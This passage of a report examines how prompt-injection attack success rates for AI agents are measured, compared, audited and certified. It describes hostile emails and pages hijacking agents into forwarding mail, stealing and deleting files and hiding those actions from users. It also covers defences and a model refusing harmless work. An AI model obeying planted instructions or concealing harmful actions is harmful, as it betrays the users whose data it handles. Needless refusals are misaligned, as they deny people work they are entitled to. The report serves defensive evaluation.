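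That model is long out of date, but newer ones show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, starting with the original planted instruction. If it failed, other language models used the agent's response to rewrite the instruction, for up to 64 tries. The original instructions succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent, and the rewritten ones on 31% to 95%.

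Adaptation also reversed the ranking of two agents. With the original instructions, the attack success rate was 0.5% against GPT-5.5 and 2.1% against Sonnet 5. After adaptation, attackers succeeded on 65% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 31% against Sonnet 5. A buyer's choice between the two would therefore depend on which test they saw.

Attackers described as "adaptive" can differ greatly in ability. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested several models, mainly Google's own Gemini 4 Argon, using 16 attacking agents that shared notes and copied each other's best attempts. When earlier Gemini Flash models ran the attack, they broke Argon in at most about 1% of 100 scenarios within 150 tries. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and 34% within the full 320.

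The attackers' success rates also depended on what information they could access. Letting an attacker based on Gemini 3.8 Flash read Argon's reasoning raised the attacker's success rate from zero to 8%. In another test, Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, and its success rate rose from 65% to 95% when it could save strategies that worked in one scenario and use them in the next.

Kurakin and colleagues have no obvious reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of their employer's model, which makes the 34% figure more credible. But they switched off the protections that normally surround the model, and the attacker's goal was an unrelated and usually harmless tool call, such as recording a blood pressure reading during a tutoring task. They chose harmless goals to test whether the model follows a stranger's instructions, not whether it recognises danger. The figure therefore isn't the rate at which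 a product based on Argon would leak data. They also report that recent Gemini models score below 1% on attacks carried over from a public competition, and a company could use either kind of figure in its advertising.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

An attacker who can send one email can usually send 25. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 5% per attempt, that chance is about 40% after 10 attempts and 72% after 25.

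| Success rate per try | After 10 tries | After 25 tries | After 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 40% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 72% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.6% | Almost 100% |

A formula that assumes independent attempts can't reliably convert one company's score into another's, because real attempts are not independent. When CAISI repeated attacks for five harmful tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have been almost 100%. One reason it was lower is that the attacks often worked on some tasks but rarely on others, and repeating an attack that almost always fails adds few successes.

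Learning by attackers has the opposite effect. If Argon's attackers had kept the same chance of success per try as in their first 150 tries, the formula predicts that they would have broken about 26% of scenarios by the 320th. They actually broke 34%, probably because they improved with practice. In real use, the defender may learn too. A mail service could block a sender after several suspicious messages, making later tries less likely to succeed.

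Testers also have to decide how to combine repeated runs. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) notes that the average success rate over all runs can differ from the share of cases in which the attack usually works. Suppose a tester runs ten hostile emails five times each, and every email works in two of its five runs. The average success rate is 40%, but the rate is zero if an email must work in most of its runs to count, and 100% if it must work only once.

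*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers report the variation between runs and the worst result as well as the average. The paper covers agents that do security work, such as finding software flaws, but the advice applies equally well to office assistants, because leaking an employee's mail in one run out of five does harm even if the other four runs are safe.

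### One competition, several scores

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a large public contest with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which describes the same contest, states that participants hijacked every model at least once.

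Participants wrote text for a marked place in an email, file or web page, and the agent then had one turn to act. The participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to make the agent take. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer concealed it from the user.

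Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded least often, in 0.5% of attempts. But participants found at least one working attack for 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours in the main rounds, or 35%. When the researchers later replayed 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model, 2.5% of them worked on Opus 4.5. A company that expects persistent attackers would probably find the 35% figure more useful than the 0.5% figure, because it measures how much of the test a determined crowd could eventually break rather than how often a typical attempt worked.

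Other ways of counting would also have changed the scores. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its official rate was 8.5% because attempts in which it failed to hide the action did not count as successes. A user whose data is destroyed is harmed even if the agent mentions it afterwards.

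The contest was a much better basis for comparison than separate tests by each developer. The models faced the same rules, participants did not know which model they were attacking, and most models attracted between 130 and 160 people. However, a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results, and the organisers turned off extended reasoning for most but not all models. Dziemian and colleagues warn against using the percentages as measures of security in real deployments. The ranking is more informative, but it applies only to the models as the organisers configured them.

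A score from "the Gray Swan competition" also needs a date. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios for each round, so a better score in a later round could be due to a safer model or easier scenarios.

### Tools and tasks

An assistant with no tool for forwarding mail cannot forward it, however badly its model behaves. A supplier could test that version, report that 0% of attacks succeeded, and sell the assistant with forwarding as an option. The result would be accurate for the version tested, but customers could learn little from it about the security of the version with forwarding.

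Test results can also depend on how an agent acts on other systems. In the competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.9% of the time when it called tools directly and 16.2% of the time when it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Dziemian and colleagues used different scenarios for the two settings, so the method of control may not be the only cause of the difference.

The attacker's goal can have an even larger effect. In Chen and colleagues' adaptive test, attackers succeeded on 41% of tasks when they only wanted to change Sonnet 5's answer, but on 8% when they wanted the model to change something in the application. *LongPIBench* shows a similar spread for a single defence, which let through 40% of attacks when the model summarised email and 100% when it reviewed papers or screened CVs.

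An average over different attack goals gives them equal weight, even if some are much more serious than others. One of CAISI's five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. If a new version of an agent stopped sending the emails but started stealing files just as often, its average would stay the same. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately.

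### The legitimate work that a defence blocks

*Semantic Overlays* (2026) points out that a detector blocking everything has an attack success rate of 0%. An office assistant that refused to read any email would get the same perfect score. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless the tester also measures how much ordinary work the assistant can still do.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares two defences, DeBERTa and PromptArmor, that each let through 7.5% of attacks. The agent's utility, a measure of how well it completed its tasks, was 90% with PromptArmor but only 40% with DeBERTa. CaMeL, the design that runs the user's request as a restricted program, let through 2.5% of attacks but had a utility of 27.5%. The reported percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests a test of about 40 cases, so the small differences may be due to chance, though the gap between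 90% and 40% probably isn't.

False alarms are another problem. Chen and colleagues asked models to identify pages with planted instructions, and the most accurate general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. An email filter with that error rate would block nearly 30 emails a day for an employee who received 200 harmless ones. The researchers' own small detectors had false alarm rates of only 1% to 7%, but the researchers had trained them on other pages from the same benchmark.

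Even the false alarm rate depends on how researchers count refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify at least a quarter of the pages. On pages in their original web format, its false alarm rate was 6.5% if the researchers ignored refusals and 23.6% if they counted each one as an alarm. The second figure is probably more useful to a customer, because an assistant that refuses to process a harmless page has failed to do its job.

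Many tests leave out this information. Chen and colleagues compared their benchmark with nine earlier ones and credited only two of those with including harmless text that a detector might mistake for an attack. Baek and colleagues found that only 7 of 22 attack studies tested a defence. They want researchers to report how defences affect legitimate tasks, along with delays, extra model calls and the amount of human intervention. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences, reports how detectors affect ordinary tasks when there is no attack. One detector that let few attacks succeed left the system with an average utility of only 15%.

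A defence can also cause new failures while preventing others, and its seller could truthfully advertise only the failures it prevented. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) describes a test of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, some of them planted by an attacker. In one setting, a defence prevented 15 of the answers the attacker wanted but caused 15 others.

### Two vendors, 2% and 20%

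Suppose two vendors, Cedar and Elm, sell office assistants. Cedar advertises an attack success rate of 2% and Elm one of 20%. Their test reports, if a buyer can get them, show these choices:

| Choice | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | A fixed public list from last year | Rewritten after each failure |
| Tries per task | 1 | Up to 25 |
| What counts as success | Mail reaches the stranger | The model requests the forwarding tool |
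| Tools in the test | Read mail, reply to the sender, forward to approved addresses | Read mail, reply, forward to anyone, open files |
| Harmless mail blocked | Not reported | 1% |

Elm may well be safer than Cedar. If Cedar's 2% applied independently to each try, its rate after 25 tries would be about 40%, twice Elm's 20%. Elm's test also used better attackers and counted requests that its harness might have blocked. Cedar's low score may be partly due to blocking a lot of legitimate mail.

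But Cedar may also be safer. The attempts in Elm's test were not independent, so the 0.9% figure is only a rough guide. Elm's harness might carry out every request the model makes, while Cedar's limit on forwarding could stop most leaks even if an attacker fooled the model every time. If Cedar sells its assistant with that limit switched on, the limit should count as a real protection. The two percentages are not enough to determine which assistant is safer. That would require testing both against the same attackers, with the same budget and the same definition of a leak.

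Elm has tested its product more thoroughly but looks ten times worse. A buyer who compares only the headline figures would reward Cedar for its easier test and give Elm a reason to make its own test easier next year.

### Whether common benchmarks solve the problem

Vendors could make their results easier to compare by using the same benchmark. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, according to Baek and colleagues. Agent Security Bench has ten scenarios, more than 400 tools and 27 methods of attack and defence. Researchers can use either benchmark to compare defences on the same tasks and measure their effect on legitimate work. If Cedar and Elm had both run the same version of AgentDojo with the same attacks, a buyer would know considerably more than they can learn from the two advertised percentages.

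Results from the same benchmark can be compared, but the leading models now resist many of the fixed attacks that benchmarks use. In *The Devil is in the Context*, every configuration had an attack success rate of 0% on the original benchmark cases. On newly written cases, the rate was 17.5% without a defence and between 2.5% and 20% with one. If every product scores zero, the benchmark can't rank them, and a buyer might wrongly conclude that they are all secure.

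Researchers can keep a benchmark's tasks but replace its attacks, as Kurakin and colleagues did with 80 AgentDojo scenarios. An existing adaptive attack succeeded in two of the scenarios, while their own attack succeeded in six within 25 tries. These counts are too small to support much of a conclusion about which attack is stronger. But once testers choose their own attacks, a buyer can no longer tell from the benchmark's name how hard the test was.

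Two "AgentDojo" scores may come from different tests, because CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, created a separate version called *AgentDojo-Inspect*. CAISI improved on the original by fixing bugs in its scenarios and adding more dangerous attack goals, such as running a malicious program and sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger.

The same model can also score very differently on different benchmarks. *Semantic Overlays* cites a result in which 70% of attacks on GPT-5 succeeded on the PIArena platform. Dziemian and colleagues place GPT-5 among the robust models in the Gray Swan competition that carried out harmful actions in only 1% to 3% of attempts. The tests involved different tasks and attacks, so these results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to say how secure GPT-5 is without naming a test.

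The benchmarks also have gaps in coverage. Ten of the 11 that Baek and colleagues examined test single agents, so they would miss an attack that passes from an office assistant to a purchasing agent. Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, such as a false memory that takes effect weeks later. This may slightly overstate the gap, because Baek and colleagues describe a benchmark called AgentLAB that plants malicious memories in one phase and exploits them in another.

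Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that developers may tune their models to a well-known benchmark. They suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a set that changes regularly. This would help, but outsiders would find the changing set harder to reproduce. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers who build adaptive attackers don't release them, for fear of misuse. As a result, competitors and customers often can't repeat the tests that best reflect a determined attacker. A single organisation could avoid this problem by running the same private attacks against every product, much as Gray Swan did.

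### What a test report must state

A buyer can't interpret an attack success rate without at least these facts:

- **The product:** the version of the model and harness, the tools and permissions, the protections switched on, and the date of the test.
- **The attacker:** what text the attacker controlled, what the attacker could see, and which people or models wrote the attacks.
- **The budget:** how many tries the attacker had for each task, and whether the attacker could learn from earlier tries or other tasks.
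- **The test set:** the name and version of any benchmark, the changes made to it, and the number of tasks.
- **Success:** the exact event that counted, who or what checked for it, and how often it occurred without an attack.
- **The calculation:** what the tester divided by what, how the tester combined repeated runs, and the result for each type of harm.
- **The cost:** how many legitimate tasks the agent completed with and without the defence, how many false alarms there were, and how the tester treated refusals.

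Small tests can easily miss a weakness. An agent that resists all the attacks in 40 independent tasks could still have a true failure rate of about 7%. Its reported failure rate would be 0%, the same as for an agent that resisted all the attacks in 4,000 tasks.

For Elm's assistant, most of this would fit in a short paragraph: "In October 2026, we tested version 3 with forwarding enabled and approval prompts off. A language model wrote hostile emails for 200 tasks and revised them after each failure, for up to 25 tries. The assistant requested the forwarding tool in 40 tasks (20%). Without an attack, it never requested the tool in those tasks. With the filter on, it completed 91% of ordinary tasks, compared with 94% with the filter off. The filter blocked 1% of harmless mail." The full report would add the model and harness versions, the attacking model and the results for each type of harm.

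Vendors can publish these details without revealing a working attack, though they may worry that doing so would help attackers. Dziemian and colleagues, for example, published their competition's rules, scoring method and testing software but withheld most of the successful attack texts.

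## What an audit or certificate can show about an agent

Elm's test report included enough detail for a buyer to interpret its 20% attack success rate, but Elm chose the tasks, ran the test and wrote the summary itself. Buyers look to audits and certificates so that they don't have to rely on a vendor's own account.

Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets a security claim, based on evidence that others can check. It requires someone to state the claim, someone to gather evidence for it, and someone with no stake in the result to check whether the evidence supports the claim.

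Suppose a vendor claims that its office assistant "protects mail against prompt injection" and supplies a year of records showing that its filter blocked 10,000 hostile emails. An auditor confirms that the records are genuine and that the filter never stopped running. The buyer still can't tell whether a stranger's email could make the assistant leak an employee's messages, because all 10,000 emails might have been copies of one old attack. If the vendor had stated a threat model, such as an attacker who rewrites each email after a failure, the auditor could have rejected the records as the wrong kind of evidence.

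### Certificates for how a company is run

Large vendors can often show a buyer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. Outside auditors issue these documents, which mainly concern the vendor's organisation.

To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, a certification body checks how the company manages its AI risks. The company decides which of its activities the certificate covers, and it may leave out controls from the standard's list if it gives a reason. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* lists the topics covered by the rules for certifiers, including impartiality, conflicts of interest and the auditors' knowledge of AI. The independent check is therefore fairly strong, but it does not cover whether an assistant obeys hostile emails.

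SOC 2 reports follow rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The vendor describes its system and controls, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. A Type 2 report might show, for example, that managers approved access for every new employee the auditor sampled. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the scope of SOC 2 does not include risks specific to agents. The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors of AI applications to check whether a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 report had AI risks in scope, and to look separately for records of attack tests by independent specialists.

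These documents are still useful because many agent failures have ordinary causes. An auditor reviewing access to production systems might have questioned the blanket deletion permission at PocketOS if the agent's account had been in the sample.

### A certificate for the agent itself

AIUC-1 deals with the agent more directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the scheme in 2025. According to Zeltser, it has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, and AIUC has mapped them to MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's list of agent risks.

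The accounting and audit firm Schellman, the scheme's first accredited auditor, describes how a vendor gets certified. AIUC's staff help the vendor close any gaps in its policies and technical protections. AIUC then attacks the agent with realistic scenarios, including prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls. Finally, an outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the vendor conforms. Sensiba, another audit firm, adds that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts. A buyer can learn little from the number of prompts without knowing whether the attackers revised them after each failure.

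An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months. To keep it, the vendor must repeat the technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a company that sells a customer service agent. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Quarterly testing is frequent for a certification, but a supplier could still replace the model between tests.

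Zeltser identifies three weaknesses in AIUC-1 certification. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives audit firms a reason to be quick and easy to work with. Zeltser considers AIUC's multiple roles the most serious problem, because the company writes the framework, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the vendors it certifies. It also accredits the auditors, whereas outside bodies accredit the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001.

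AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since they would have to pay for losses caused by a badly tested agent. This incentive is real but applies only to losses that the policy covers and the customer discovers. An assistant that leaks email for a year without the customer noticing might never lead to a claim.

Despite these faults, an AIUC-1 test report is the only one of these documents that a buyer can expect to describe an outsider's attacks on the finished agent. The buyer should read the report, not just look for the certificate, and check that the tested tools and model versions match the product on offer.

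### What developers disclose

Some developers publish a system card, a document that describes a model or product and the tests the developer ran on it. A good card can contain attack success rates and the conditions under which they were measured. But the card is the developer's own account, and it often covers a model without the harness and tools that a customer will use.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept those that could act with little supervision, were open to the public, handled general tasks, and had either substantial public interest or a prominent developer. They selected 12 chat assistants, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. They looked for 45 pieces of information on each agent, 8 of them about safety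 and evaluation.

| What the researchers looked for | Result among 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Internal safety results | None disclosed for 25 |
| Testing by third parties | No information for 23; documented for 3 |
| System card for the agent, not just its model | 4: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use |
| Sandbox or similar isolation | Documented for 9 |
| Any protection against harmful actions | None documented for 9 |
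| Compliance standards such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | None documented for 5 |

Developers were much more likely to publish evidence about their companies than about their agents. For example, HubSpot, whose Breeze platform lets businesses build agents, listed certifications such as SOC 2 and mentioned that an outside firm had carried out a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in. But Staufer and colleagues found no description of the test's method or results, so customers could not tell whether Breeze had resisted prompt injection.

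The Index measures what developers disclose, not how secure their agents are. Staufer and colleagues used public documents and did not test any agents, so a developer with excellent but unpublished test results would count as having disclosed nothing. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies sent substantive comments. Most of the table's categories concern safety in general, which includes harmful answers and dangerous capabilities as well as hijacking, so the number of agents with published results on prompt injection could be even lower. The information is almost a year old, and it covers the best-known products, whose developers probably have more staff for this work than most.

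Outsiders can score agents without the developers' help. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes an assessment of 100 commercial and public agents that covered their exposure to attack, the damage a takeover could do and their defences. Only 11% met the assessors' requirements, and nearly all met the conditions under which a single hostile document could take them over. But the assessors had to set the pass mark themselves, and another team could reasonably set a different one.

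### Contract terms and missing evidence

A buyer who can't get evidence before signing can still use the contract to require some later. The contract can oblige the vendor to keep records, report incidents and give the customer's auditor access, although it doesn't make the agent harder to attack.

NIST's Internal Report 8621, published in November 2026, summarises the agency's May workshop on AI incidents. As ExecutiveGov reports, participants pointed out that model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other suppliers may hold the technical records an investigator needs, and that buying through an intermediary can make those records harder to obtain. They wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to preserve evidence.

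Participants in the workshop also said that some evidence of an incident might not exist. Tools that monitor networks, computers and logins may miss a prompt injection, so participants wanted records of the agent's reasoning and execution. They warned that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because agents' behaviour varies. To contain an incident, responders may have to revoke the agent's permissions, because disconnecting one computer won't stop an agent that has access to several online services.

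According to MeriTalk, participants saw a conflict between keeping detailed records of prompts, outputs and tool calls for investigators and protecting the private information in them. An office assistant's records could amount to a second copy of the employee's mailbox. NIST has set no deadline for its planned work on logging. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* describes an earlier NIST report that found no widely accepted standards for monitoring tools, so an auditor can't simply check that a vendor uses an approved one.

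Internal Report 8621 records the views of workshop attendees and does not count cases in which suppliers withheld evidence. Recent incidents suggest that a contract should set a deadline for notification. Parnes, whose company sells incident response services, writes that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. A vendor might defend a similar delay if its contract only required it to report incidents "promptly", but not if the contract required it to report them within 72 hours.

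### New audit laws and promises

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The annual audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. They apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

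To keep audits independent, the law bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. AIUC sells insurance to the companies it assesses, so an organisation in its position would probably have trouble meeting the rule on financial interests. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the law's main duties and up to $3 million for later ones.

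Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors examine whether a developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements. One requirement is to follow the developer's own framework for handling catastrophic risk, so a developer with an undemanding framework would have less to comply with. The engrossed version of the Act, which preceded the governor's signature, requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". These cover how to plan an audit, gather evidence and stay independent, but don't specify which attacks an agent should withstand. The framework must also explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards, but few exist for agent security.

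The audit doesn't cover most agent security. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. An agent that broke into a hospital's systems by itself could qualify if the harm were large enough, but an office assistant that forwarded a company's mail to a stranger almost certainly wouldn't. The auditor would look at how the developer protects unreleased models from theft, but not at how a customer configures the agent's harness.

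California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and would let the public report misconduct. The registry could help buyers avoid auditors with bad records. The bill would not set the audit criteria, which would have to come from whichever law required the audit. California's main law on advanced AI models, SB 53, does not require independent audits.

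On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Even a company acting in good faith would have to choose its auditor's criteria, and two companies could choose very different ones. The National Law Review notes that the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend independent external auditors, so they have the same problem.

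### Two schemes that fixed the threat model first

Other parts of the computer industry have agreed on what auditors should check. Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408), uses documents called protection profiles, each covering one type of product, such as a firewall or a smart card. A profile lists the threats, the assumptions about where people will use the product, and the security requirements that follow from them. A maker who claims that a product meets the profile sends it to a licensed laboratory, and a government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Around 30 countries recognise one another's certificates, within limits, so a maker doesn't have to repeat the evaluation for each country.

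A laboratory can also grade an attack by assigning points for the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and product access it requires. A product passes if no attack below a certain score succeeds. A similar scale would help buyers compare tests of AI agents.

Critics object that evaluations are slow and expensive, and that each certificate applies to one version in one configuration. Shapiro (2003), in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, made a more basic criticism. Microsoft had obtained a fairly high-ranking certificate for Windows 2000 under a profile that assumed well-behaved users and no determined attackers, which made the certificate almost irrelevant for a computer connected to the internet. Shapiro could make this criticism only because the profile had to include its assumptions. A buyer could have found the same problem by reading the profile, but can't check Elm's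 claim about protecting mail in this way.

The payment card industry took a simpler approach. In 2004, the major card companies combined their security rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data. It addresses a threat that is easy to state, the theft of card numbers, and many of its requirements are precise enough for an assessor to check in minutes. For example, a shop must not keep a card's security code after the bank has authorised the payment, and it must keep its security logs for at least 12 months. Large merchants generally need a formal annual assessment, while smaller ones can usually fill in a questionnaire. The card companies did not need a general law because they can impose the standard through their contracts with banks, which pass it on to merchants.

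The most common criticism of PCI DSS is that an assessment describes a company only on the days the assessor was there. Target, a US retailer, passed its assessment in September 2013, weeks before thieves began stealing about 40 million card numbers from it. Card companies have often replied that breached businesses were not compliant when they were breached. That may be true, but it doesn't help a customer who relied on the assessment.

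| What made the schemes workable | Common Criteria | PCI DSS | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow subject | One type of product per profile | Card data | Any mailbox, database or account that a deployer connects |
| A shared threat model | Written into each profile | Follows from one asset and one kind of theft | Each vendor chooses its own |
| Requirements that a tester can check | Security functions from a common catalogue | Specific settings and time limits | Possible for the harness, much harder for the model |
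| A way to handle change | Certificate tied to one version | Annual assessments, with regular scans | Suppliers can change models and remote tools without notice |
| Someone who can insist | Government buyers | Card companies | No buyer or group of buyers with comparable power |

Agents as a whole fail the first condition, but a single kind of agent might meet it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that different types of agent need different controls, which supports writing a separate profile for each. Office assistants would be a good place to start because their makers could probably agree on a threat model. The frequent changes are harder to deal with. A certificate for one version would soon be out of date, and one that stayed valid through every change of model would prove very little. One solution would be to apply the strictest requirements to the harness, which changes less often and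 behaves predictably, and to repeat only the attack tests when the model changes.

The last condition may matter most. Merchants accepted PCI DSS because they wanted to take card payments. A vendor of AI office assistants currently loses few sales by refusing to be tested against an outside standard, though a large government buyer or a group of insurers could change that.

### An assurance statement for the office assistant

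A vendor doesn't have to wait for a profile before making a claim that others can check. Elm's statement for its assistant might look like this, with invented results:

| Part | Elm's statement |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 3, with the model and harness versions listed in the test file. It can read and send mail, edit the calendar, and open and share files |
| Claim | The assistant sends nothing to a recipient the employee has not approved, whether by email, calendar invitation or shared file |
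| Threat model | A stranger can send the employee any text, up to 25 times per task, but cannot see the assistant's answers. The claim also applies when the assistant makes a mistake with no attacker involved |
| Not covered | A stolen employee login, a dishonest tool supplier, or harmful content sent to an approved recipient |
| Harness test | A script replaced the model and requested 300 transfers to unapproved recipients, 100 by each route. None went through |
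| Attack test | In 200 tasks with hostile emails rewritten after each failure, the model requested a forbidden transfer in 40. The harness blocked every request. The assistant completed 91% of ordinary tasks |
| Independent check | A laboratory repeated both tests on the version on sale. Elm paid a fixed fee, and neither company has a financial interest in the other |
| Records | Customers can obtain the script, the task list and the logs. Other laboratories can obtain the hostile emails under a confidentiality agreement |
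| Expiry | After 12 months, or sooner if Elm changes the harness or tools. A change of model requires a new attack test |
| If the claim fails | Elm will notify customers within 72 hours and give them the records of the affected tool calls |

The harness test provides most of the support for the claim. The 200 attack tasks alone would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. The script removes much of this uncertainty because the harness should apply the same rule every time. A laboratory would still have to inspect the harness for routes that Elm forgot. The claim mentions calendar invitations because they are easy to overlook.

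Elm admits in the statement that hostile emails fooled its model in a fifth of the tasks. A competitor might use that figure against Elm, but a buyer can see that no leak resulted, and can see from the exclusions that private information could still reach an approved recipient.

The statement also doesn't cover deleting files. Elm would need to make and test a separate claim about that, for example by having the script request the deletion of a folder, withholding approval and checking whether the folder is still there.
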